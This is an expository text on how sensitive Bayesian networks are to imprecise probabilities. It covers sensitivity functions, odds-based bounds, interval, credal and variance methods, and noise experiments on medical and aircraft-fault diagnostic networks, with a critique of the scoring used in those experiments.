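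The slope can also change quickly. In the oesophagus network, one parameter is the probability that an ultrasound scan of the neck wrongly shows that the cancer has spread there. The oncologists put it at 0.07. For one patient, the sensitivity value at 0.07 was 0.53, which looks harmless. At 0.02 it would have been 4.74, and at 0.20 only 0.07. The curve falls steeply at first and then levels off. Van der Gaag and Renooij define its shoulder as the point where the slope has an absolute value of 1, which here is at about 0.05. They advise builders to examine any parameter whose value lies near the shoulder, as well as those with a sensitivity value above 1.

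The admissible deviation is useful to a doctor who acts on the most probable diagnosis. It is how far a parameter can fall, and how far it can rise, before a different diagnosis becomes the most probable. The same idea applies to a treatment cutoff. In the cancer network, x can fall to 0 without changing the advice, but can rise by only 0.097. If the question is only whether a tumour is more likely than not, x can rise to 0.486 before the answer changes.

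The sensitivity value and the admissible deviation often disagree. Van der Gaag and Renooij illustrate this with parameters from three patients:

| Parameter: the probability of ... | Value | Largest sensitivity value | Change that alters the most probable stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| a CT scan wrongly showing local spread | 0.02 | at least 2.07 | up by 0.15 |
| a certain depth of invasion, for one shape and length of tumour | 0.20 | 0.35 | down by 0.10 |
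| a CT scan wrongly showing growth into the mediastinum | 0.05 | 1.34 | down by 0.002 |

The first parameter has the steepest slope, but it would have to be more than eight times as large to change the stage. The second has a gentle slope, yet halving it changes the stage. For the third, the difference between 0.050 and 0.048 is enough to change the stage, and no expert can tell those two values apart.

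Van der Gaag and Renooij conclude that their network is considerably sensitive to imprecise probabilities, whereas Henrion and colleagues had suggested that such imprecision does little harm. But the third patient is also an example of the flat maximum. Judging from the slopes, the probabilities of the two stages differed by no more than about 0.005, so choosing the less probable stage would barely reduce the chance of a correct diagnosis. The choice could still matter if the treatments for the two stages have very different risks.

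### A limit that holds in every network

*When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2002) began as an attempt to explain surprising sensitivities found while testing SamIam, a program in which the user specifies a desired posterior and gets a list of the single parameter changes that would produce it. The test network concerned a fire alarm. Given a report that people were leaving a building, but no smoke, the posterior probability that someone had tampered with the alarm was 0.50. Chan and Darwiche wanted it to be at least 0.65. Either raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 or lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047 was enough. A change of less than 0.02 in one parameter therefore moved the posterior by 0.15.

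The prior odds of tampering rise by a factor of about 1.86, and so do the posterior odds, which is the most they can rise for that change in the prior. Chan and Darwiche prove that, in any network and with any findings, **the odds of a posterior never change by a larger factor than the odds of the parameter.**

If a probability x in the network rises to x′, the posterior odds of a disease can rise by at most the factor by which the odds of x rise. The posterior odds are the probability of having the findings and the disease, divided by the probability of having the findings but not the disease. Both are sums of products, and each product contains x, or 1 − x, or neither. The products with x grow by the factor x′/x, those with 1 − x shrink by the factor (1 − x′)/(1 − x), and the rest stay the same. The odds rise most when every product in the numerator contains x and every product in the denominator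 contains 1 − x. They then rise by a factor of x′/x divided by (1 − x′)/(1 − x), which is also the factor by which the odds of x rise. The argument also covers variables with more than two values, if the other probabilities keep the same ratios to one another.

For very small changes, the limit becomes a limit on the slope:

sensitivity value ≤ P(1 − P) / [x(1 − x)]

where P is the posterior. In the cancer network, P is 0.104 and x is 0.05, so the slope can be at most 0.0931/0.0475 = 1.96. The actual slope is 1.01, about half of that. For a large change, take x from 0.05 to 0.25. The odds of x rise by a factor of 6.3, while the posterior odds rise by a factor of 3.6.

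The limit is useful because it requires no computation with the network. For the posterior to go from 0.104 to the treatment cutoff of 0.2, its odds must rise by a factor of 2.16. The odds of x must rise by at least the same factor, so x must be at least 0.10. An expert who is sure that x is below 0.10 needs no further analysis of it for this patient. The exact flip point is higher, at 0.147. *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds* (2012) likewise derives limits on admissible deviations without using the sensitivity functions.

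### Extreme posteriors and extreme parameters

A given change in odds moves a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 0 or 1. Chan and Darwiche ask how far a parameter can move while the posterior stays within 0.05 of its present value. The table applies their limit to three posteriors and three parameters. Any change within the range shown keeps the posterior within that margin in every network.

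| Present value of the parameter | Safe range if the posterior is 0.6 | Safe range if the posterior is 0.9 | Safe range if the posterior is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.449–0.551 | 0.386–0.614 | 0.137–0.863 |
| 0.05 | 0.041–0.061 | 0.032–0.077 | 0.008–0.250 |
| 0.01 | 0.008–0.012 | 0.006–0.016 | 0.002–0.060 |

When a diagnosis is nearly certain, even a large error in one parameter changes its probability little in absolute terms. If the posterior is 0.99, an expert who puts a parameter at 0.5 could be wrong by more than 0.3 and the posterior would still be at least 0.94. But a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 makes it six times as likely that the patient does not have the disease, which matters if the treatment is dangerous.

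In the table, the safe range shrinks as the parameter approaches 0. In another case from the fire-alarm network, there is smoke but no report of people leaving, and the posterior probability of fire is 0.25. The probability of smoke when there is no fire is set at 0.01. The sensitivity function for that parameter has a slope of about 18.6 in absolute value, almost the largest the limit allows. Lowering the parameter to 0.003 raises the posterior to 0.52.

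A probability of exactly 0 is the extreme case. Suppose that two switches are independent, and that the first is on with probability 0.001 and the second with probability 0.999. Someone reports only that both are in the same position. They are equally likely to be both on or both off, so the posterior probability that the second switch is on is 0.5. If the expert had written 0 instead of 0.001 for the first switch, that posterior would be 0. Chan and Darwiche's general version of this example shows that rounding a probability to 0 can move a posterior by 0.5, however small the original probability was.

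Small parameters do not always have large effects. The fire-alarm network also contains a probability of 0.001 that people leave when there is no alarm. With the other parameters fixed, that number would have to increase to 0.923 to raise the posterior for fire from 0.25 to 0.5. The limit therefore identifies the parameters that could have large effects, but one needs the sensitivity function to find out which of them do.

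### Two or more wrong numbers

Experts make more than one error. A two-way analysis varies two parameters together, usually as a contour map with one parameter on each axis. If y is the probability of headaches in a patient with a brain tumour, the posterior in the cancer network becomes

y(0.04 + 0.8x) / [y(0.04 + 0.8x) + 0.6(0.96 − 0.8x)]

When both parameters vary over their plausible intervals, the posterior ranges from 0.043 to 0.321, which is only slightly wider than the range for x alone. The flip point for x now also depends on y. It is 0.129 if y is 0.90 and 0.184 if y is 0.65. Coupé and colleagues describe the posterior as relatively stable over this region, which is reasonable for a doctor who treats when the posterior exceeds 0.5, but not for one who treats when it exceeds 0.2.

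The formula now includes the product xy, so the effect of one error can depend on the size of another. Two parameters multiply each other only if both can apply to the same patient. The probability of a tumour given metastatic cancer and the probability of raised calcium without metastatic cancer cannot both apply to the same patient, so their effects on the prior probability of coma add up. With n parameters, the numerator and denominator can each have 2ⁿ terms, which is over a million for twenty parameters. Analysing all the combinations is therefore impractical for most networks.

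Checking one parameter at a time can miss errors that together change the treatment decision. Suppose a patient's posterior is 0.10, the cutoff for treatment is 0.2, and the diagnosis rests on ten independent findings. The expert's error on each finding could multiply or divide the odds by 1.3. A single error raises the posterior to 0.126 at most, so all ten parameters pass the check. But four upward errors raise it to 0.24, and ten raise it to about 0.6. If each error is equally likely to raise or lower the odds, there is a 17% chance that at least seven of the ten raise them, which is enough to cross the cutoff.

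In other cases, one parameter masks the effect of another. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, return to the fire alarm, now with both smoke and people leaving, and ask how to lower the posterior for tampering from 2.87% to 1%. No change to a single entry in the alarm's table can do this, but changing all the entries together can, if the odds of each shift by a factor of almost ten. A user who varied only one entry at a time might wrongly conclude that the table is irrelevant.

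Changing several parameters together can also require a smaller correction to each. In a network for detecting pregnancy, a positive blood test and a negative urine test give a posterior of 90%, and the user wants 95%. A blood test with a false-positive rate of 5% instead of 10% would be enough, and this change halves the odds of a false positive. A blood test with a false-positive rate of 5.8% and a false-negative rate of 19.1% instead of 30% would also be enough, and each of these changes reduces the odds of the corresponding error by a factor of only 1.8.

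### Interval methods

One can also carry the expert's intervals through the whole calculation instead of varying a few parameters. For the patient with headaches, the posterior probability of a tumour is lowest, at 0.005, when all five relevant parameters are at the end of their intervals that counts most against a tumour. It is highest, at 0.505, when they are all at the other end. No single parameter took the posterior above 0.30.

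This range is correct but pessimistic, because both extremes require five errors of the largest plausible size, all in the same direction. It is easy to compute only because the network is so small. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes the general model, called a credal network, in which each variable has a set of possible distributions instead of a single one. The sets can come from data, through a rule that gives an interval for each probability. Finding the exact range of a probability in a credal network is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. This is true even for graphs with few interlocking connections, where inference in ordinary Bayesian networks is fast.

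Faster methods produce wider intervals. In *Decision Making with Interval Influence Diagrams*, Breese and Fertig (2013) present a method for networks that also contain decisions and payoffs. It processes the variables one by one and keeps only a lower and an upper bound at each step, so it takes about as long as solving the network once. They tested it on the problem of an oil prospector who can order a cheap geological test, a perfect one or none before deciding whether to drill. With exact probabilities, the best plan is to order no test, for an expected payoff of 40. They then gave the probabilities of three variables a range of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, and compared their method with a check of all 1,296 combinations of end points.

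| Width of the probability ranges | Payoff, all combinations | Tests that could be best | Payoff, interval method | Tests not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.9 to 42.3 | none | 30.0 to 43.8 | all three options |
| 0.05 | 34.5 to 51.5 | none | 8.0 to 69.4 | all three options |
| 0.10 | 29.0 to 63.0 | none or cheap | −9.2 to 99.8 | all three options |

Both methods gave the same answers on whether to drill, but the fast method was useless for choosing a test, even at the smallest width. If an interval method rules out all actions but one, that action is safe. If several remain, the reason may be the method rather than the expert's uncertainty.

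### Variance-based methods

The third approach treats each uncertain parameter as a random quantity and measures how much the answer varies. Unlike an interval, the variance gives little weight to the unlikely case in which every error is large and in the same direction. Analysts then divide the variance among the parameters with Sobol indices. A parameter's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned its exact value. Its total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned the exact values of all the others. The total index is larger than the first-order index when the parameter's effect depends on other parameters.

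The prior probability of a brain tumour in the cancer network is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose each of its three parameters is equally likely to lie anywhere in its plausible interval, independently of the others.

| Parameter: the probability of ... | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| metastatic cancer | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| brain tumour, with metastatic cancer | 20.3% | 22.4% |
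| brain tumour, without metastatic cancer | 74.2% | 74.9% |

About three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from the parameter x, which also has the largest sensitivity value. About half of the total index for metastatic cancer comes from its interaction with the other two parameters. The prior has a standard deviation of 0.065 and an average of 0.159, about twice the 0.08 that follows from the expert's own values, because her intervals extend much further above her answers than below them. A builder who noticed this would want to ask her whether 0.05 is really her best guess for x.

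For a prior probability with independent parameters, the first-order index is the squared sensitivity value times the parameter's variance, divided by the total variance. The sensitivity value is the slope when every parameter is at its average, so the index combines the slope with the expert's uncertainty.

In *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024) compute Sobol indices by adding each uncertain parameter to the network as an extra variable. This took at most 14 seconds on average in their tests on eight networks, including Hepar II, the liver network from Warsaw. Their method cannot treat two probabilities from the same distribution as uncertain at once, because they must change together.

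They also report that one-at-a-time analysis is a poor guide to the indices. In a network built from a European survey about the COVID-19 pandemic, the rank correlation between the sensitivity values and the first-order indices was only 0.51. This is hard to reconcile with the formula above. They analysed a prior probability and gave all 55 uncertain parameters the same variance, so the two rankings should have been identical. Interactions cannot explain the difference, since they affect only the total index. The reported figures need checking, but the case for analysing several parameters together does not depend on them.

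Nakamura, Nishino and Yasuda (2026) make it practical to include every parameter. Their paper, *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach*, gives an exact method for computing the variance of a prior probability when all the parameters are uncertain. The method is fast for the kind of graph on which exact interval calculations remain hard. They tested it on 70 published networks of yes-or-no variables, the largest with 122 variables. Converting a network into a suitable form and computing the variance took at most 10 seconds in total, and computing the variance alone took at most 0.025 seconds. The method only approximates the variance of a posterior, which is a limitation for diagnosis.

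One of their networks models the activity of algae and has 43 parameters. They made each parameter about as uncertain as an estimate from nine observed cases. One of the two possible chlorophyll levels then had a probability of 0.528, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so a decision that depends on whether the probability is below 0.55 would be very uncertain. They next reduced the variance of one parameter at a time to a tenth of its original value. The most effective reduction lowered the standard deviation only to 0.054. That parameter belonged to a different variable, dissolved oxygen, so someone inspecting the chlorophyll table could easily have overlooked it. When uncertainty is spread over many parameters, making the most influential one more precise may not help much.

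Software for the simpler analyses is freely available. SamIam finds single changes and changes to a whole table, the R package bnmonitor draws sensitivity functions, and a method called YODO computes sensitivity values for all the parameters at once. Users have to check what a program's Sobol indices refer to. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2021), Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli use them to measure the influence of findings, not of parameters. Such an index helps a doctor decide which test to order, but it does not show which of the expert's numbers is risky. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which fits a network to data on public attitudes, uses Sobol indices to find the most informative variables, and separately changes entries in the probability tables to see how far its conclusions depend on those entries.

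## Large random noise and the average probability of the true disease

Variance methods measure how much a probability changes when every parameter is uncertain, but not how often those changes would mislead a doctor. To find that out, researchers treat a finished network as correct, add random noise to its parameters and run it on patients whose diseases they know.

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* by Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996). They added large random errors to the parameters of networks for liver and bile diseases, and also tested the effects of simplifying variables and leaving diseases out of the network. They concluded that even highly imprecise probabilities may not impair diagnosis significantly. Wang (2004), in *Building Bayesian Networks*, traces the common belief that Bayesian networks tolerate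 inaccurate numbers largely to these experiments. Henrion and colleagues, from the same group, summarise the noise tests and try to explain the result.

### How large is a given amount of noise?

Adding a random error directly to a probability can push it below 0 or above 1, so the experimenter has to cut it off at those limits. Henrion and colleagues add the error to the log-odds instead. They compare this to Fechner's law in psychology, under which the smallest difference in weight or brightness that people notice is roughly constant on a logarithmic scale.

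Symmetric noise of size σ multiplies a parameter's odds by 10 to the power of a normal random error with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.2, a typical upward error multiplies the odds by about 1.6, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.61. At σ = 1, it multiplies them by 10. The table shows the range that contains about two-thirds of the noisy values.

| σ | Typical factor | Parameter of 0.01 | Parameter of 0.5 | Parameter of 0.8 |
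|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.006–0.016 | 0.39–0.61 | 0.72–0.86 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.003–0.031 | 0.24–0.76 | 0.56–0.93 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.001–0.092 | 0.09–0.91 | 0.29–0.98 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.0001–0.50 | 0.01–0.99 | 0.04–0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.00001–0.91 | 0.001–0.999 | 0.004–0.9998 |

For comparison, the oncologist's interval of 0.6 to 0.9 around her 0.8 corresponds to a σ between about 0.24 and 0.4.

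The noise is symmetric only in log-odds. Half of the noisy values lie above the original parameter and half below, but their average is closer to 0.5 than the parameter itself, because a small probability has much more room to rise than to fall. At σ = 1, the noisy versions of a parameter of 0.01 average about 0.06.

Ng and Abramson (1991), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, show how much the choice of noise matters. Pathfinder is a network that diagnoses 63 diseases of the lymph system from more than 100 symptoms, and it got 59 of 60 classic cases right, or 98.3%. When Ng and Abramson added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the conditional probabilities themselves, the figure fell to 70.7%. Even a standard deviation of 0.005 lowered it to 90%. They then repeated the test with noise in the log-odds, and left probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 alone. With a standard deviation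 of 0.25, which typically moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.06, the network still got 90.3% right. (They used natural logarithms, so this is a σ of about 0.11 on the base-10 scale.)

Ng and Abramson attribute the difference to probabilities at or near 0 and 1. Noise added directly to the probabilities gives a small positive probability to symptoms that the expert considered impossible with a disease, so those symptoms no longer rule it out. An error of only 0.005 can also raise a probability of 0.001 to six times its value.

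### Three networks and 291,200 runs

The networks in the 1996 experiments are parts of CPCS (Computer-based Patient Case Simulation), which covers diseases of the liver and bile ducts. They contain two, three and four diseases and have 42, 146 and 245 variables respectively. The full network was too large and too densely connected for the inference programs of the time.

The researchers had too few real patient records for reliable results, so they generated patients from the full network. A program drew a value for each variable in turn, using its probabilities given the values already drawn for its parents. The researchers therefore knew which diseases each simulated patient had. They presented each patient's findings in five phases, roughly in the order a doctor would learn them. Phase 1 contained only what the patient would volunteer, such as abdominal pain. Each later phase added findings,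 and Phase 5 included expensive and invasive tests such as biopsies.

The score was the probability the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over all cases. If the network gave a disease a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 for a patient who had the disease and 0.2 for a patient who didn't.

The researchers added noise to the links, leaks and priors separately, at σ = 1, 2 and 3. For each combination they made ten noisy copies of each of the three networks, which gives 270 noisy networks, or 273 with the originals. They ran every case on each version of its network, for a total of 291,200 runs, which implies 3,200 test cases across the three networks.

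### The losses under noise

Without noise, the networks did better as findings accumulated. In Phase 1, the three-disease network gave the true diagnosis an average probability of only 0.22. By Phase 5, the average over the three networks was 0.978.

The networks also gave much more accurate probabilities for diseases that were absent than for diseases that were present. On average, they assigned a probability of 0.73 to the presence of a disease the patient had, and 0.97 to the absence of one the patient did not have. Henrion and colleagues had expected this, because they had deliberately given most of the simulated patients at least one disease, whereas each disease has a low prior probability in the networks. If a disease has a prior of 0.01 but half of the test patients have it, the correct odds for a test patient are 99 times as high as the network's. So even the undisturbed networks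 were not quite right for these patients.

Noise lowered the score at every noise level and for every kind of parameter, but Henrion and colleagues call the losses surprisingly small for errors of this size. Noise in the links lowered the score most. Noise in the leaks or priors lowered it less, and the two effects were indistinguishable in the two larger networks.

The three kinds of noise also harmed different patients:

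| Noise in | Probability given to diseases that are present | Probability given to the absence of diseases that are absent |
|---|---|---|
| links | fell significantly | no detectable effect |
| leaks | no detectable effect at σ = 1 or 2 | fell significantly |
| priors | fell slightly but significantly | fell slightly but significantly |

The losses did not stay small throughout. At σ = 3, performance declined sharply when the noise was in the leaks or the priors.

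### Missed diseases and false alarms

The noisy-OR formulas given earlier for the weight of a finding show why links and leaks have opposite effects. The weight depends on both the link and the leak if the finding is present, but only on the link if it is absent. Suppose the link is 0.8 and the leak is 0.01, and an error multiplies or divides the odds of one of them by 100, which is typical at σ = 2.

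| Parameter in error | Finding | No error | Odds divided by 100 | Odds multiplied by 100 | Average of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| link | present | 1.90 | 0.68 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| link | absent | −0.70 | −0.02 | −2.60 | −1.31 |
| leak | present | 1.90 | 3.90 | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| leak | absent | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

A link cannot exceed 1, so with a leak of 0.01 the weight of a present finding cannot exceed 2. Overestimating the link adds at most 0.1 to the weight, while underestimating it can remove nearly all of it, so on average link noise weakens the evidence for the disease. Link noise also makes an absent finding count more heavily against the disease, because a link close to 1 implies that a patient with the disease almost always has the finding. Both effects lower the posterior, so the network misses more of the diseases that are present. A lower posterior improves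 the score for patients without the disease, but that score was already 0.97 and could not rise much.

With the leak, the limit is instead a lower one, since a leak that is far too high can reduce the finding's weight as evidence only to zero. A leak that is far too low can increase the weight without limit, because the finding then seems almost never to occur without the disease. Leak noise therefore strengthens the evidence on average. It harms patients who have the finding for some other reason, because the network treats the finding as near-proof of a disease they don't have.

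Henrion and colleagues derive the effect of link noise from the concavity of the weight as a function of the link: its curve flattens as the link rises. Concavity is not quite enough, because noise in the log-odds also raises the average of a small link. If the link is 0.05 instead of 0.8, the same two errors raise the average weight of a present finding from 0.77 to 0.97. The explanation works for findings that the disease usually causes, and these provide most of the evidence.

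They explain the effect of the priors in less detail, but it follows from Bayes' rule. With a single disease, an error in the log-odds of the prior produces an equal error in the log-odds of the posterior. If the prior odds are ten times too low or too high, a posterior of 0.9 becomes 0.47 or 0.99, which average 0.73. The same errors raise a posterior of 0.1 to 0.27 on average. Noise in the prior thus lowers the score both for diseases that are present and for diseases that are absent.

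### Errors that cancel in the average

Henrion and colleagues attribute the small overall losses to their score, which is linear in the reported probability. Reports that are too high therefore cancel those that are too low if the reports average out to the right value.

In their example, a disease is present in 70% of the patients with a certain set of findings. System A always gives these patients a probability of 0.7. System B is severely noisy and gives 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, which also averages 0.7. System A scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. System B scores 0.70 when it gives 1 and 0.46 when it gives 0.4, which also averages 0.58. (The paper prints 0.56 for both, but its terms, 0.49 and 0.09, add up to 0.58.) Henrion and colleagues conclude that noise of this kind does not matter.

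The two systems differ on other measures. Suppose a doctor diagnoses the disease whenever its probability is above one half. With system A she always diagnoses it and is right for 70% of patients. With system B she is right for 70% of the patients given a probability of 1, but for only 30% of those given 0.4, because she doesn't diagnose the disease in them. That makes her right for 50% overall, no better than a coin toss. Under the quadratic scoring rule, system A scores 0.79, and system B scores 0.70 because each of its probabilities is wrong by 0.3.

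The table adds system C, which always gives a probability of 1.

| System | Probability given | Average probability of the truth | Correct at a cutoff of ½ | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.58 | 70% | 0.79 |
| B | 1 or 0.4 | 0.58 | 50% | 0.70 |
| C | 1 | 0.70 | 70% | 0.70 |

System C has the highest average probability of the true disease, although it assigns probability 1 to a disease that three patients in ten don't have. Exaggerated probabilities can raise the average because it is not a proper scoring rule. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a noisy network can get a better score because it disagrees with the undisturbed one.

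They also describe system B as well calibrated because its probabilities average 0.7. Calibration normally has a stricter meaning, that a share x of the patients given a probability of x have the disease. System B fails this test at both of its values, since 70% of patients have the disease whether it gives them a probability of 1 or 0.4.

Symmetric noise in a parameter also need not cancel out in the posterior. Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues illustrate this in *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks* with a version of the cancer network. They consider a patient who has raised calcium but is not in a coma, and vary the probability of coma in patients with raised calcium but no brain tumour. At the expert's value of 0.8, the posterior probability of a tumour is 0.125. It falls to 0.087 if the parameter is 0.7 and rises to 0.222 if the parameter is 0.9. The average of these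 two posteriors is 0.155, which is higher than the 0.125 obtained with the expert's value.

Onisko and Druzdzel repeated the 1996 test on Hepar II, the liver network from Warsaw, with σ from 0 to 3. The average probability of the true disease rose with the noise. They attribute this to the priors, which are small for every disease in the network, so noise tends to increase them. But the posteriors for individual patients moved so much that the ranking of the diseases changed. The noise therefore improved the network's score on the 1996 measure while changing some patients' diagnoses.

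Ng and Abramson's results also show that an average can mislead. They recorded the gap between the leading disease and its nearest rival. With normally distributed log-odds noise of standard deviation 0.25, the average gap in the correctly diagnosed cases rose from 0.79 to 0.83, although the share of correct diagnoses fell from 98.3% to 90.3%. The average quadratic score, which covers all the cases, fell from 0.88 to 0.83.

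### From a robust score to robust decisions

Henrion and colleagues measured the quality of diagnoses, but a doctor wants to make good decisions. They argue that errors generally affect decisions less than they affect diagnoses, so if noise doesn't reduce the quality of the diagnoses, the decisions should be at least as robust.

The first half of this argument is sound. As with a wrong cutoff, when an error changes the doctor's action, she loses U times the distance from the correct posterior to the cutoff, where U is the combined loss from the two possible mistakes. This loss is never more than U times the error, so if every patient's posterior is nearly right, her losses are small.

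But a stable average does not show that every patient's posterior is nearly right. System B has the same score as system A, yet the doctor who relies on it does no better than if she tossed a coin. If a correct decision is worth 1 and an error 0, then U is 2, and she loses 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4 whenever system B gives a probability of 0.4. This happens half the time, so she loses 0.2 on average. The inference from diagnosis to decision would be valid if diagnosis were scored with a measure that penalises each error separately, such as the quadratic score.

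The harm also depends on the cutoff. A doctor who treats when the probability of disease is above 0.3 would treat all these patients whichever system she used, so she would lose nothing by using system B.

The example proves that the score could have stayed the same even if the noisy CPCS networks had led to bad decisions. To find out whether they did, one has to count correct diagnoses or look at the individual posteriors.

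### Posteriors near 0 and 1

Henrion and colleagues offer another explanation for the small losses, which is less vulnerable to this objection. Many of the correct posteriors were close to 0 or 1, where noise hardly changes them.

They examined this by adding noise directly to the log-odds of a posterior. They used log-odds because the errors in the weights of independent findings add up on that scale, and the sum of many independent random errors is approximately normal by the central limit theorem.

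At σ = 0.3, the average noisy posterior differed most from the correct one, by only about 0.021, when the correct one was about 0.25 or 0.75. The errors cancelled exactly when the correct posterior was 0.5, and the difference was almost zero when it was near 0 or 1.

The average is stable at both 0.5 and 0.99. A correct posterior of 0.5 ends up between 0.33 and 0.67 in about two-thirds of cases, and the average holds only because the errors cancel. A correct posterior of 0.99 stays between 0.980 and 0.995, so each patient's posterior is nearly right. A posterior of 0.75 is the most troublesome for a doctor with a cutoff of one half, because it ranges from 0.60 to 0.86 in two-thirds of cases and falls below the cutoff about 6% of the time.

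Posteriors become extreme as findings accumulate, because evidence grows faster than random error. Suppose each independent finding adds an average of 0.5 to the log-odds of the true disease, with a random error whose standard deviation is also 0.5, and ignore the prior. With one finding, the error outweighs the evidence 16% of the time. Four findings add an average of 2 to the log-odds but only double the standard deviation of the error, to 1, so the error outweighs the evidence about 2% of the time. With sixteen findings, this almost never happens.

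This explanation therefore fits Phase 1 much less well than Phase 5, where the average probability of the true disease was 0.978. A doctor who has only heard the patient's complaints is less protected against inaccurate probabilities than one who has the biopsy results. And a probability "close to 0" is good enough only if missing the disease is not especially dangerous.

### More noise than an expert would produce

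Kipersztok and Wang (2001) argue in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities* that log-odds noise is a valid model of an expert's imprecision only when the noisy values have a single peak. When σ is large, most values cluster near 0 and 1, forming two peaks. At σ = 3, the noise moves a parameter of 0.5 below 0.01 or above 0.99 half the time, and 42% of the time it moves a parameter of 0.8 below 0.5.

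Wang places the limit at a σ of about 1, though the exact point depends on the parameter. The second peak appears at a σ of about 0.6 for a parameter of 0.5, about 0.9 for one of 0.8, and about 1.25 for one of 0.01. Wang compares noise beyond the limit to an expert who judges a probability to be near zero when it may be close to one. All three noise levels in the 1996 experiments were at or above 1.

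Henrion and colleagues had seen the two peaks and described such noise as very extreme. They thought this made the small losses all the more impressive. Onisko and Druzdzel consider σ = 3 unrealistic and observe that many parameters change drastically even at σ = 1.

The point has limited force as an objection to the overall conclusion. The score fell steadily as the noise increased, so if the loss was modest at σ = 1, it should be smaller at the σ of 0.24 to 0.4 that matches the oncologist's interval. The more serious problem is that the score can miss wrong diagnoses at any noise level.

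Kipersztok and Wang's objection is stronger against the contrast between links and leaks. They argue that the differences between patients with and without a disease may not be valid, because Henrion and colleagues observed them only under extreme noise. The formulas support them on the size of the effect but not on its direction. With a link of 0.8 and a leak of 0.01, link noise at σ = 0.3 lowers the average weight of a present finding by only about 0.02, and leak noise raises it by about 0.001. An expert's ordinary imprecision would therefore cause almost no systematic shift towards missed diseases or false alarms.

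Kipersztok and Wang also reject the average posterior as a measure, because it hides how much individual posteriors vary. They propose recording how far noise moves the most probable causes in the ranking, and tried this on three networks for diagnosing aircraft faults.

Van der Gaag and colleagues agree that a distribution with peaks at 0 and 1 no longer has the meaning the experimenter intended, but other noise models also have drawbacks. Normal noise can be added directly to the probability and impossible values discarded, but near 0 this removes mostly low values and so raises the parameter's average. Cutting the noise off at equal distances on both sides preserves the average but allows hardly any error in a parameter close to 0 or 1. When they compared this second method with log-odds noise in the cancer network, the results were quite similar. However, that network has no truly extreme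 parameters, and they warn that the similarity may not extend to real networks.

### Other kinds of network

Henrion and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to every Bayesian network. Their networks use the noisy-OR and its extension to graded variables, as did most large diagnostic networks at the time, and noise may affect other kinds of dependence differently. Onisko and Druzdzel regard this as a possible, though less important, reason why their own results were less reassuring. In Hepar II, only about half of the variables fit the extended noisy-OR even approximately. Van der Gaag and Renooij found that some small changes had large effects in their oesophagus network, and they suggest that sensitivity differs from one application to another.

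The noise was also random, and Henrion and colleagues note that the systematic biases psychologists have found in human judgment might have other effects.

Finally, they expect networks used for prediction to be more sensitive than networks used for diagnosis. In diagnosis, many findings can bear on the same disease and push its posterior towards 0 or 1. Prediction runs from causes to effects and may depend on a single parameter. If a patient in the cancer network is known to have a brain tumour and raised calcium, the predicted probability of a coma is the oncologist's estimate of 0.8, so any error in her estimate is an equal error in the prediction.

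## Random noise and the number of correct diagnoses

Mechanics and doctors who consult a diagnostic network usually check the most probable fault or disease first, so noise harms them when it changes the order of the diagnoses. Henrion and colleagues used the average probability of the true disease as their score. This average can stay the same while the order changes, so later researchers examined the order itself.

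### Aircraft faults

The three aircraft networks that Kipersztok and Wang tested use findings from routine maintenance to rank suspect parts from most to least probable. According to Wang, the researchers used 23 real maintenance scenarios and added noise separately to the priors, the conditional probabilities and the leaks, at five levels from σ = 0.1 to σ = 1. They generated 100 noisy networks for each combination of scenario, type of parameter and noise level, 34,500 in all, and recorded how many places the suspect parts moved in each ranking.

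The table shows one scenario at σ = 0.5.

| Suspect part | Original posterior | Average noisy posterior | Standard deviation | Places moved (median) | Places moved (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1 | 2.9 |

The average posteriors are close to the original ones, but the leading suspect no longer ranked first in about half of the runs. Its original posterior of 0.40 was only 1.4 times the runner-up's 0.29, a difference of 0.14 on the logarithmic scale. Airplane parts have prior failure probabilities below about 0.00001, so multiplying a part's prior by some factor multiplies its odds against a rival suspect by nearly the same factor. If the priors of parts 1 and 2 have independent noise of σ = 0.5, and either part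 alone would explain the findings, the noise reverses their order 42% of the time. Even at σ = 0.1, it does so 16% of the time.

Noise in the priors had by far the largest effect in all three networks. In the most sensitive network, this noise lowered the leading suspect by about one place on average at σ = 0.1, and by two to three places at σ = 1. Noise in the conditional probabilities moved it by less than one place, even at σ = 1. The other two networks were much less sensitive to noise in the priors.

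Wang also reports that, at σ = 0.5 or more, the leading suspect in the sensitive network has a 90% chance of dropping out of the top five. Wang seems to have misread the 90th percentile. If a drop at the 90th percentile takes the part out of the top five, the chance of that happening is at least 10%, but it could be far below 90%. Even a 10% chance is serious for an airline, which may have to delay or cancel a flight if a mechanic starts with the wrong parts.

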